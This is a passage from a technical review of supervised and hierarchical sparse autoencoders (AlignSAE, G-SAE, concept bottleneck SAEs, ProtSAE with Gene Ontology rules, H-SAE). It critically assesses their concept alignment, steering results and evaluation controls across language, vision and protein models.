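where the sum runs over the six slots. If the correct slot has strength 3 and the others 0, the fraction is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. If a wrong slot also has strength 3, the fraction falls to 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.79. So the loss rewards a strong correct slot and silence in the other five.

The separation loss discourages free features from duplicating the slots. It adds up the squared correlations between every slot i and every free feature k:

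L_sep = Σᵢₖ corr(zᵢ, zₖ)².

The answer loss makes the slots useful for predicting the answer a:

L_ans = −log P(a | z_concept).

For each relation, a small network predicts the first token of the answer from the strength of the correct slot. Because the strength is a single number, the network can do better than learning which answers are common only if the strength varies with the answer. The birth-city slot may therefore fire more strongly for some cities than for others, and its strength is not simply a measure of confidence.

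The total loss is

L = L_SAE + L_align + 0.01 L_sep + 0.5 L_ans.

The SAE first trains for 100 epochs (passes through the data) only to reconstruct activations, then for 500 epochs with the other losses added. Yang and colleagues compare these phases to training a language model on general text and then fine-tuning it.

### The swap test

To find out whether a slot can control the model, Yang and colleagues ask about one relation and push the activation towards another:

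h′ = h + αvⱼ,

where vⱼ is the decoder's direction for slot j and α is the strength of the edit. In one example, GPT-2 answered a question about a birth date with "24, March, 1964". After they added the university direction with α = 2, it answered "Wesleyan University". A swap counts as a success only if the new answer is correct for the same person.

This is a demanding test because the added vector is the same for everyone, so it cannot contain the answer. The later layers have to look up where this person studied.

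| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct slot is strongest, wordings used in training | 0.232 | 1.000 |
| Swap success | 0.040 | 0.847 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

With six slots, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.167, so the slots at layer 0 were barely better than chance. That early in the network, the representation of a question's last token contains little information from the words before it. At layer 6, the correct slot was the strongest for 91.2% of questions in new wordings, such as "alma mater" in place of "university". The same people appeared in training, so this figure measures generalisation to new phrasing, not to new people.

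The reconstruction error at layer 6 is about 1,100 times as large as at layer 0. Yang and colleagues did not normalise the activations, which usually grow with depth, so this ratio does not measure how much binding increases the error. A comparison with an ordinary SAE at layer 6 would isolate that effect.

Swap success at layer 6 rose from 0.54 at edit strength α = 1 to 0.85 at α = 2, then dropped to 0.23 at α = 10. Among failed swaps, 75% at α = 2 and 83% at α = 10 still produced the right type of answer, such as a major that wasn't the person's own. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger edits set the type of answer more reliably. Across all 1,000 swaps, however, the share of answers of the right type fell from 96% to 87%, so the stronger edit was less reliable at setting the type overall.

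Parts of the paper's appendix report a swap success rate of 94.8%, but without stating the strength used or providing a supporting table. The layer comparison, the test of different strengths and the ablations all give 84.7% or 85%, so the lower figure is more reliable.

Yang and colleagues also had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, free text that GPT-2 wrote with and without steering. They conclude that steering preserves quality. But the unsteered text already scored 1.0 for coherence, the lowest possible score, so the test could not detect a loss of coherence.

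### Reading a concept and controlling it

Yang and colleagues removed one loss at a time and tried a range of swap strengths for each version. The table gives each version's best result.

| Version | Slot accuracy, new wordings | Answer accuracy, new wordings | Swap success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No alignment loss | 0.167 | 0.809 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
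| No separation loss | 0.689 | 0.809 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No answer loss | 0.172 | 0.809 | 0.720 | 100 |

Answer accuracy is 0.809 in every row because GPT-2 is frozen and answers from its own activations, which the SAE does not affect. The constant accuracy is therefore not evidence that binding concepts does no harm, since a meaningless list of concepts would have given the same result.

The other columns show that a slot can be good for reading a concept without being good for controlling it, or the reverse, because reading depends on the encoder and steering on the decoder. Without the separation loss, the strongest slot was still correct for 69% of questions, but hardly any swaps worked. This is probably because the free features already reconstructed the information about the relation, so reconstruction didn't depend much on storing it in the slot's decoder direction.

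Without the answer loss, the slots identified the relation no better than chance, even on the wordings used in training. This is puzzling because the alignment loss was still training them to identify it, and a linear classifier can learn such a task easily. Something may have gone wrong in that run. Repeating the ablation with several random seeds would show whether the answer loss is necessary.

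Skipping the first phase of training raised the reconstruction error by 61%, but slot accuracy changed by less than 2%. The first phase seems to help the free features more than the binding.

### What supervision guarantees

Supervision produces the one-to-one match between relations and slots, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. On a measure of how exclusively a single unit carries a concept, AlignSAE scored 0.173 and an ordinary SAE scored 0.000. They note that the zero is expected because ordinary training doesn't reward a unit for carrying exactly one of their concepts. The comparison therefore shows that the losses had their intended effect, but it provides little evidence about how GPT-2 organises relations.

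Yang and colleagues also estimate how many features each concept is spread over, and report about one for AlignSAE and hundreds or thousands for an ordinary SAE. The comparison favors AlignSAE because, by their definition, its count covers only the six slots and so could not exceed six.

They did not train a control with shuffled labels, and only some of their results would be likely to hold up against one. Suppose each relation has two training wordings, and a researcher assigns the 12 wordings to the six slots in random pairs. One slot might then stand for both "What was her major?" and "When was she born?" The encoder could probably learn this assignment perfectly, because 12 wordings are easy to tell apart in an activation with 768 entries. The accuracy of 1.00 on familiar wordings is therefore weak evidence that the encoder learned the six relations.

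New wordings would be a better test, since an encoder trained on the random pairs would have no basis for placing "alma mater". Swaps would probably fail too, because a direction that mixes majors with birth dates does not specify either one. These two results, 91.2% and 84.7%, are the best evidence that the slots correspond to something GPT-2 uses. But the case was unusually favourable because the researchers had generated the training data from the same six relations, which made the prior correct by construction, as the wiring diagram was for the simulated zebrafish.

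### Two relations in a row

A harder task requires GPT-2 to combine two of 20 relations. When asked "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", it has to name Dominic, who reports to Avery, and then Dominic's friend Gerald. Yang and colleagues trained an SAE with 20 slots and 100,000 free features, so that the slot for "reports to" fires when the model produces the first name and the slot for "friend of" fires when it produces the second.

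The correct slot was the strongest every time, but at most 7.86% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary SAE, between 1.5% and 2.7% succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on attention to many earlier tokens, so an edit at one position in one layer cannot redirect the whole computation.

A plain linear probe also identified the relation with nearly 100% accuracy, but using its weights as steering directions changed the answer less often than AlignSAE did. Slot accuracy therefore cannot explain AlignSAE's advantage in steering. The best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which the property moves the activation, because a classifier also gives weight to entries that help it cancel noise. A decoder's directions are better suited to edits because it learns them by reconstructing activations.

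This comparison leaves out the simple alternative of averaging the activations for each relation and adding the difference between two averages. That method needs the same labels as AlignSAE but no training. Makelov and colleagues used much the same method to build their supervised dictionary from the indirect-object circuit.

Yang and colleagues also used the slots to track what GPT-2 learned during training. On the two-relation task, the model memorised its training questions long before it could answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. The slot for the first relation was correct 38.4% of the time after 10 epochs and 100% after 40, and accuracy on new questions jumped only later. The relation was therefore readable before the model could use it reliably, which fits the poor results of the swaps.

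### A list of 91 relations

To test a longer list, Yang and colleagues took 91 relations from FB15K, a knowledge graph of facts about films, places, people and other subjects. The correct slot was the strongest for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of test questions with new wordings or people, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Some relations had very few examples. The one linking continents to countries had four, and its slot was among the least accurate.

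These results concern reading and reconstruction, not whether the 91 slots can control the model, and the two-relation task suggests that accurate slots do not guarantee control. The knowledge graph contributed only a list of relations and examples of each, because the alignment loss treats all relations as unrelated. The loss penalizes confusing a film's director with its producer as much as confusing the director with a county seat.

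### G-SAE: a probe inside the autoencoder

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design, G-SAE, on the larger model Llama-3-8B. G-SAE reserves one unit for each labelled concept and adds a single loss to the reconstruction error, with no separation loss. The added loss is the logistic loss of an ordinary probe, averaged over the concepts, so each reserved unit is in effect a probe that shares a decoder with the other features. Unlike AlignSAE's alignment loss, it allows several concepts to be present at once.

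The labels cover toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and telephone numbers. To measure how well a single feature isolates a concept, Härle and colleagues train a decision tree on all the features. Let a₀ be the accuracy of the best single feature and a₁ the accuracy of the next best after removing it. The score is

FMS = a₀ × ½(local + global),

where local = 2(a₀ − a₁), and global is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding further features. For Shakespearean style, G-SAE had a₀ = 0.89, local = 0.34 and global = 0.95, which gives 0.57. An ordinary SAE scored 0.28.

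The average score over the three data sets rose from 0.27 to 0.52, and the average accuracy of the best feature rose from 0.70 to 0.86. An ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match a single G-SAE feature. For every concept, the most informative feature was the one Härle and colleagues had reserved for it. As with AlignSAE, this mostly confirms that the SAE learned its labels. A logistic probe on the raw activations would be a stronger baseline than an ordinary SAE, given how well such probes did in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

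G-SAE's average local score was 0.29, so removing the reserved feature reduced accuracy by about 0.145, from 0.86 to roughly 0.72. That is about as accurate as an ordinary SAE's best feature. The reserved feature therefore seems to have added a better detector without removing the concept from the free features. AlignSAE's separation loss addresses this problem, and its ablation suggests that the leftover information can interfere with steering.

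Härle and colleagues also added the labels to an existing SAE. This gave higher FMS scores than training with the labels from the start, but the language model predicted text less well from the reconstructions. On a scale where 1 means that the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from its own activations, adding the privacy labels later scored 0.897, compared with 0.991 for training with them from the start. The drop was much smaller for toxicity and Shakespearean style.

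### Does supervision improve steering?

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering with them, concluded that even simple baselines steer better than unsupervised SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform such baselines. It also points out that researchers had made no dedicated effort to label SAE features with supervised methods. If better labels are enough to find a good feature, some of the benefit of reserved slots may be available without retraining the SAE.

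Härle and colleagues tested G-SAE alongside steering vectors computed directly from labelled data (DiffVec), which helps to separate the value of the labels from the value of the SAE. The success rate in the table averages two scores, one for the presence or absence of the concept and one for text quality.

| Method | Less toxic | More Shakespearean | Both | Less private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
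| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE matched or beat the alternatives on every task. It led DiffVec by only 0.01 on toxicity and tied with it on the combined task, so labels alone account for most of the improvement on those two tasks. Its lead was larger on style and private information, where DiffVec hardly improved on the unsteered model.

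G-SAE can scale the strength of each edit to how much of the concept is present. Härle and colleagues credit this scaling for the toxicity result, but it cannot be the explanation, because they fixed the scaling factor at 1 whenever they steered a single concept. The scaling was active for the 24 privacy labels and could have helped there.

### Concept bottlenecks

Researchers had used reserved units for named concepts before they applied the idea to SAEs. A concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, predicts a set of concepts from its input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone:

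x → c → y.

A bird classifier might first estimate the wing colour and beak shape, then score each species using a weighted sum of these estimates. Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the final label. AlignSAE and G-SAE analyse a finished network from outside, whereas this classifier bases every prediction on the listed concepts. A poor list can therefore directly reduce accuracy. For example, if two species differ only in their song and the list has no concept for song, the classifier cannot tell them apart.

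A 2024 version for generative models adds a second channel for information the list leaves out, along with a loss that keeps the two channels separate. AlignSAE divides its dictionary in a similar way.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng et al., CVPR 2026) combines a bottleneck with an existing SAE. The work uses an SAE with 65,536 features on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Kulkarni and colleagues first score each feature for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, an automated tool gives the feature the best-fitting name from a list and scores the fit. For steerability, they show a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP, and activate the feature. They ask LLaVA for one word that describes the image and measure how close the word's meaning is to the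 feature's name.

| | Steerability above average | Steerability below average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Interpretability below average | 25.03% | 36.26% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that fewer than 19% of features are both interpretable and steerable. The relationship between the two scores is more informative than that figure, which depends on using the average as the cutoff and so always leaving many features below it. Interpretability is above average for 38.7% of features, and steerability for 43.9%. If the scores were unrelated, 17.0% of features would be above average in both, which is close to the actual 18.8%. A clear name is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature can control the output. For example, a feature named "file cabinet" made LLaVA answer "fax".

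The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want. It had at least one feature for 96.3% of 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 55.3% of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, even though its training images came from ImageNet. The naming tool may account for some of these gaps. It gives each feature a single name, so a concept counts as missing if a near-synonym always fits slightly better.

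### Pruning weak features and adding the missing ones

To build their concept bottleneck SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues add each feature's two scores and delete the features with the lowest totals. A feature that scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.1 on the other has the same total as one that scores 0.5 on both, so pruning does not guarantee that every remaining feature is useful in both ways.

They then freeze the remaining features and train a small second autoencoder beside them, with a unit for each concept on the user's list that the remaining features do not already cover. Its training has three goals:

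- reconstruct the information lost through pruning,
- match concept labels that CLIP itself assigns to the images,
- make the concept units steerable, by means of a loss that passes edited activations through the autoencoder again.

Using CLIP's own labels removes the need for human annotators, which Härle and colleagues name as a main limitation of G-SAE. However, the new units inherit CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP confuses two kinds of tool, the units will too, and checking them against the same labels will not reveal the error.

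Compared with an ordinary SAE, the combined model improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average, across tests with LLaVA-type models and an image generator. Some of this gain comes from pruning, because deleting low-scoring features raises the average even if the remaining features don't change. For example, if four features score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, deleting the weakest raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6. A comparison with the pruned SAE without the concept list would isolate what the new units add, and a control that replaces the list with random words would show how much of the gain depends on the user's choice of concepts.

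### Language models with built-in concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes models trained with a concept bottleneck from the start. Since no suitable list of concepts existed, the company made one by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merging them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator then labelled over a trillion tokens of text. This prior comes from the same kind of text the model learns from, so it should fit better than a dictionary written for other purposes.

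The bottleneck sits just before the final step that computes the logits. It splits the activation into a part for known concepts, a part for concepts the model discovers by itself, and a residual for whatever remains:

h = h_known + h_discovered + h_residual.

Each logit is a dot product with h, so it splits in the same way. If the three parts contribute 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the logit is exactly 5.0. Each known concept has its own share of the 3.0, and a user can strengthen or weaken the concept by changing its contribution. Unlike a probe, this decomposition shows what the model adds to its output. Whether a concept's name is right still depends on how accurately the concept unit follows its labels.

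To measure how the concept module affects efficiency, Guide Labs trained models with and without it at matched amounts of computation, over a range of three orders of magnitude. They tested ordinary language models, which predict one token at a time, and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. The module caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed about constant as the models grew. Larger models also predicted the known concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

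The largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, 4% of them in the concept module. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in their data and training methods, so the matched experiments are better evidence of the module's effect on performance.

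The small loss of efficiency may be due more to the design than to the list of concepts. Information that fits none of the 33,000 concepts can still reach the output through the discovered concepts and the residual, so even a poor list may do little harm. Training one of the smaller models with scrambled concept labels would test this. If that model were just as accurate but sent more information through those two parts, the small loss of efficiency would not be evidence that the concepts suit the model. The share of each prediction that passes through known concepts would then be a better measure of the list than accuracy.

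## Gene Ontology rules in a protein language model

AlignSAE's slots come from a flat list of concepts, so it cannot test whether the relations between concepts also help. The Gene Ontology has a vocabulary and rules that connect its terms, and researchers have imposed both on an SAE for a protein language model.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which biologists write as a string of letters. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that the protein language model ESM-2 is trained on sequences with about 15% of the residues hidden, which it learns to predict from the rest. This training uses no labels for what a protein does, but the sequences contain patterns related to function. For example, many proteins hold a zinc ion with particular residues at regular intervals, so a model that predicts residues well may come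 to represent zinc binding.

The Gene Ontology describes proteins with three kinds of terms: molecular functions such as "zinc ion binding", biological processes such as "sodium ion transport", and cellular components, which are places in the cell. Relations such as "is a", "part of" and "regulates" link the terms.

### Matches found without labels

Bonnie Berger's group at MIT tested how much of this vocabulary appears in an SAE trained without it. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2, then compared the features with the Gene Ontology. Many features were closely associated with a term, with matches at all levels of the hierarchy, from broad to specific.

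With thousands of features and thousands of terms, some pairs will match by chance. Simon and Zou (2024) ran a control for this in *InterPLM*, using the smallest version of ESM-2. They compared SAE features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds still detected single types of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

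Simon and Zou scored recall leniently, counting a domain (a section of a protein) as found if the feature fires anywhere in it. They chose this rule because features are often more specific than the database's labels. One feature fires on just two positions in a domain hundreds of residues long, so its recall is 1.0 by this rule but would be 0.011 if every residue counted.

Some features also differed in generality. Three matched the beta barrels of one family of receptors. One of these fired almost exclusively on that family (F1 of 0.998), while the other two also fired on other beta barrels (F1 of 0.793 and 0.611). So an unsupervised SAE already recovers part of the vocabulary and some of its levels, but it isn't guaranteed to have a feature for each term.

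### From a probe to a named feature

In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) provide that guarantee through supervision. They trained SAEs on the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, using labels for 77,647 proteins from Swiss-Prot. Like AlignSAE, ProtSAE has named features for the concepts of interest and free features for everything else.

Training starts from a concept predictor, which is an ordinary linear probe. It estimates the probability of term i as

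πᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where x is the activation of one residue minus the SAE's decoder offset. Most labels apply to whole proteins, so the method pools the predictions over all residues.

The named feature then reuses the probe's direction and learns only how far to stretch it:

encoder weights for term i = exp(rᵢ) wᵢ.

If wᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and rᵢ is 0.7, the encoder weights are about (1.2, 1.6). This rescaling lets the feature's strength adapt to reconstruction without changing its direction. The reconstruction loss cannot alter wᵢ. When Liu and colleagues allowed it to, reconstruction improved slightly, but the named features became much worse at predicting their terms.

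Without an added constraint, the SAE rebuilt activations mostly from its free features, so Liu and colleagues added forced activation. Whenever πᵢ exceeds 0.5, the named feature must be at least as strong as the average free feature. If the average strength is 0.8 and the named feature's is 0.3, ProtSAE adds 0.5. As expected from this design, at least 99% of the predicted terms then took part in reconstruction when 100 or more features were active.

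### A ball inside a ball

The rules enter through ELEmbeddings, a method that Kulmanov, Liu-Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced in *EL Embeddings* to turn an ontology into geometry. Each class is a ball with a centre c and a radius r. "A is a B" means that ball A lies inside ball B:

‖c_A − c_B‖ + r_A ≤ r_B.

Suppose "zinc ion binding" has its centre at (0.6, 0.3) and a radius of 0.2, while "metal ion binding" has its centre at (0.3, −0.1) and a radius of 0.8. The centres are 0.5 apart, and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 is less than 0.8, so zinc binding is a kind of metal binding. The reverse fails, since 0.5 + 0.8 is more than 0.2. If the zinc ball had a radius of 0.4, it would stick out by 0.1, and that excess would be the loss:

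loss = max(0, ‖c_A − c_B‖ + r_A − r_B − γ),

with the margin γ set to zero.

The method represents other relations as shifts. For "every A is part of some B", it moves ball A by a vector that stands for "part of" and requires the result to lie inside ball B. Rules about overlapping classes ("anything that is both A and B is a C") are harder because the overlap of two balls is not a ball, so Kulmanov and colleagues had to approximate it. Later methods such as Box²EL and TransBox, which *DELE* (2024) describes, use boxes, whose overlap is also a box.

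ProtSAE treats the probe's weights wᵢ as the centre of term i and the offset bᵢ as its radius, then adds the ELEmbeddings losses to the training objective. This has a direct consequence for predictions. The difference between the two terms' scores is

(w_A − w_B)·x + b_A − b_B ≤ ‖w_A − w_B‖ ‖x‖ + b_A − b_B.

If x has a length of at most 1, the inclusion condition makes the right-hand side zero or negative. The probe then never gives zinc binding a higher probability than metal binding, which is correct because zinc is a metal. This isn't guaranteed for longer activations. For x = (3, 4), which has length 5, the scores in the example are 3.2 for zinc and 1.3 for metal, or probabilities of 0.96 and 0.79. Activations with thousands of entries are usually much longer than 1 unless researchers rescale them, so in practice the rules probably make the predictions more consistent but don't guarantee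 consistency.

The radius also has to be positive, but a probe for a rare function would normally have a negative offset. The weights must therefore compensate to keep the feature from firing on most proteins.

Kulmanov and colleagues prove that if the total loss reaches zero and γ is not positive, the balls form a valid model of the ontology. But a low loss is weak evidence that an ontology suits the network, because any hierarchy of "is a" rules, even a scrambled one, can give zero loss if all the balls share a centre and the more general terms have larger radii. Only the labels prevent ProtSAE from reaching such a solution.

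### Comparison with ordinary SAEs

Liu and colleagues tested ProtSAE on predicting Gene Ontology terms for held-out proteins, separately for each of the ontology's three parts. The table gives averages, with about 1,000 active features for each SAE. F-max is a per-protein, F1-type score at the best threshold, and AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Method | F-max | AUPR | AUROC |
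|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.421 | 0.340 | 0.511 |
| Gated SAE | 0.441 | 0.368 | 0.533 |
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on ESM-2 | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE clearly beats the ordinary SAEs, which were trained without labels. The linear probe is a fairer comparison, and against it ProtSAE scores higher on F-max and AUROC but lower on AUPR. The lead on F-max may not mean much, because that score was erratic. On molecular functions, the gated SAE's F-max was 0.340 with 382 active features, 0.667 with 561 and 0.400 with 841, although its AUROC barely changed.

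The ordinary SAEs also did surprisingly badly, with an AUROC close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. By contrast, Kantamneni and colleagues found SAE probes only slightly worse than probes on raw activations. Another baseline, SpLiCE, scored 0.329, far below guessing, so the calculation may penalise methods that leave many terms without a score.

Reconstruction worsened only slightly. In the next table, a "loss recovered" of 1 means ESM-2 predicts residues as well from the SAE's reconstructions as from the original activations, and 0 means it predicts them no better than when the activations are set to zero. The figures are averages over the three parts of the ontology.

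| Active features | AUROC, TopK SAE | AUROC, ProtSAE | Loss recovered, TopK SAE | Loss recovered, ProtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.540 | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.686 |
| 100 | 0.560 | 0.741 | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| 500 | 0.559 | 0.785 | 0.924 | 0.918 |
| 1,000 | 0.565 | 0.797 | 0.984 | 0.974 |

Using the named features worsens results by at most about 0.02, and the difference shrinks as more features become active. As with Steerling-8B, a small difference does not show that the concepts fit the model.

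To measure concept alignment, Liu and colleagues chose 15 terms and collected 5,000 proteins with each term and 5,000 without it. They then found the ten features with the highest F1 scores for each term. ProtSAE's features had higher average and maximum scores than those of the ordinary SAEs, on a plot that runs from 0.65 to 0.90. Because the two groups are the same size, a feature that fires on every protein would score 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), so scores near the low end of that range are very weak evidence of alignment.

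Where a feature fires within a protein is more informative, because protein-level labels do not specify it. The feature for "iron ion binding" fired strongly on a part of a bacterial receptor that recognises and transports iron. Liu and colleagues show similar pictures for zinc and manganese, but there the training labels marked the binding residues, so agreement was expected.

To test steering, they took proteins related to one of seven terms, masked the half of each sequence that mattered least for the term, and had ESM-2 fill in the gaps with and without a boost to the term's feature. With the boost, the predicted structures were more similar to those of natural proteins with the same term. In a separate example, steering towards "DNA-binding transcription repressor activity" gave a protein that shared 30% of its sequence with its closest natural counterpart but had a very similar predicted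 structure (TM-score of 0.829, where 1 is identical).

The steering results compare ProtSAE with no steering, not with an ordinary SAE or a random direction. A new protein with a similar structure also may not have the same function. Liu and colleagues boosted each term together with its more general terms, so this test also used the ontology's hierarchy. Repeating the test with the term alone, or with unrelated general terms, would show whether the hierarchy contributed.

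### Do the rules add anything to the labels?

Liu and colleagues also retrained ProtSAE with the labels but without the ELEmbeddings losses. They report a clear drop in both AUROC and reconstruction, which they plot without giving numbers. This suggests that the rules contribute something the labels alone do not.

The ablation may understate the value of the hierarchy. Benchmarks for protein function usually add the broader terms above each label, so a protein labeled "zinc ion binding" is also labeled "metal ion binding". If these labels follow that practice, the version without rules still learned much of the hierarchy from them.

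But the ablation compares the real rules only with no rules, and the drop in reconstruction is a reason for caution, because it is not obvious why a rule that zinc is a metal should help an SAE reconstruct activations. A simpler possibility is that the losses act as general regularisation. They pull the weights of many pairs of terms together, which may help terms with few examples whatever the pairs are. In most pathway-wired networks, random pathways did as well as real ones, so this possibility should be tested with a randomised-prior control that shuffles the terms among the ontology's positions and leaves the protein labels unchanged.

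Two of Liu and colleagues' example rules make this control more important. Under one rule, anything that is both "cutinase activity" and "biological regulation" is a "positive regulation of protein kinase B signaling". Cutinase is an enzyme that breaks down the protective surface of plants, and it has no evident connection to that signalling pathway. Under the other, anything that is part of "conjugation", a form of mating between cells, is "mammary stem cell proliferation". These may be errors in the write-up. If training used rules like these, ProtSAE improved despite them or for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

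### Errors and discoveries

All of these scores depend on annotations that are far from complete. Biologists have tested most proteins for only a few functions, if any, so a missing term usually means that nobody has tested for that function. When a feature fires on a protein that lacks the matching term, the activation may be an error or may reflect a function that nobody has recorded yet.

Suppose 100 proteins bind zinc but only 60 are labelled as zinc-binding. A perfect feature fires on all 100, but its measured precision is 0.60 because the 40 unlabelled proteins count as errors. A poor feature that fires on the 60 labelled proteins and on 40 that do not bind zinc gets the same score.

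Liu and colleagues use only annotations with stronger evidence, mostly from experiments. This removes doubtful labels but does not fill in missing ones, and it may create more of them. Their training loss treats every missing term as a "no", so it penalises a feature named for zinc binding when it fires on a zinc-binding protein that lacks the label. The rules can add a general term that follows from a specific one, but they cannot supply a function that nobody has tested. Missing labels are less of a problem for an unsupervised SAE because they affect only its evaluation.

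Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) face the same problem in *RumiFold*, which trains a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures. They matched 13.7% of their SAE features to Swiss-Prot or Gene Ontology labels, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. They treat their scores as lower bounds because missing annotations counted as negatives. This is correct for precision, but missing labels can also inflate recall. If only 60 of 100 zinc binders are labelled, a feature that fires on just those 60 would have a measured recall of 1.0 but a true recall of 0.60.

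Some apparent errors have turned out to be gaps in the database. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on one residue of a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and the exception is listed in another database, InterPro, as containing the pattern. A second feature led them to a missing label for a type of protein-cutting domain. A third suggested binding sites in a group of enzymes, but these sites still need validation. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* automates such checks with more than 20 annotation sources and comparisons of local structure, and identifies at least 491 missing annotations.

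These checks can confirm only what another source already contains or what a similar structure suggests. A few confirmed cases are not enough to estimate how often a feature is wrong. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a random sample of unannotated proteins on which the feature fires and a second sample on which it does not. The two samples should be equally similar to proteins with known functions, because similarity alone is a strong clue to function. RumiFold's score for predicting Gene Ontology terms falls from 0.683 to 0.508 on proteins that share less than half of their sequence with any training protein.

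A laboratory could then test both samples for the function without knowing which sample each protein came from. If 30 of 50 proteins in the first sample bound zinc and only 5 of 50 in the second did, most of the feature's apparent errors would be discoveries, but if only 5 bound zinc in each sample, most would be errors. The laboratory could also mutate the residues on which the feature fires and compare the effect with mutations elsewhere in the protein, which would show whether the feature had found the residues responsible for the function.

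A cheaper version of this test needs no new laboratory work. ProtSAE uses the November 2021 release of the Gene Ontology, so researchers could list the unannotated proteins on which its features fire and count how many have since gained the corresponding term through an experiment, again compared with a matched sample. There are many candidates, since SAE features from a newer protein model are already available for 6.8 billion proteins, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). The test is limited by the number of proteins that biologists have studied experimentally since the 2021 release, and they tend to choose proteins that already look interesting.

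## Hierarchies and graphs built into sparse autoencoders

ProtSAE needs a list of terms, labels for thousands of proteins and rules that connect the terms. Other methods use only the form of a hierarchy or graph. They may, for example, place 16 specific features beneath every general one, but the features acquire their meanings during training.

Even an ordinary SAE makes assumptions about how concepts are structured. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that SAEs with standard ReLU units assume a flat boundary separates each concept from the others. It argues that an SAE succeeds only to the extent that such assumptions match how concepts are organised in the data. An unordered list of features is a poor match for nested concepts.

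### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

In the earlier dog and corgi example, the sparsity penalty caused absorption. Absorption can also occur in a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty. A TopK SAE can use only k features per input, so merging "dog" and "corgi" into one feature leaves room for another.

Absorption breaks the basic rule of a hierarchy, that a parent feature fires whenever its child does. When corgis have their own feature, the dog feature stops firing on them, so switching off the dog feature would not remove corgis from a model's output. Absorption can get worse as the dictionary grows, because more breeds get their own features and the dog feature stops firing on those too.

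### A small dictionary under every parent

According to the theory of Park and colleagues, the vector for "corgi" is the dog vector plus an offset. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues built this idea into a hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), which they describe in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025). It processes an activation x in three steps:

1. A top-level dictionary encodes x and keeps the 32 strongest features.
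2. Each of these parents has a small dictionary of its own, with 16 or 64 sub-features. A matrix Vⱼ projects x into a space of 4 or 8 dimensions, where the small dictionary picks its single strongest sub-feature.
3. A second matrix Uⱼ maps the result back to the original space, and the H-SAE adds it to the parent's contribution.

The reconstruction is therefore

x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ],

where the sum runs over the 32 active parents, and zⱼ and dⱼ are the strength and direction of parent j. If "dog" is not among the 32, its small dictionary doesn't run and its corgi sub-feature cannot fire. This gating rules out absorption between a parent and its own children. It doesn't stop the top level from learning a separate corgi feature, which could still absorb "dog".

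Gating also saves computation. The H-SAE has about 16,000 parents with 16 sub-features each, or roughly 256,000 sub-features in total, but it runs only 32 small dictionaries per input. The projections add less than 2% to the top-level encoder's computation. The training loss includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that the parents have to be useful without their sub-features.

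Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. An H-SAE with 64 sub-features per parent reconstructed activations as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the H-SAE had many more features than a standard SAE the size of its top level and could use 64 of them per input instead of 32.

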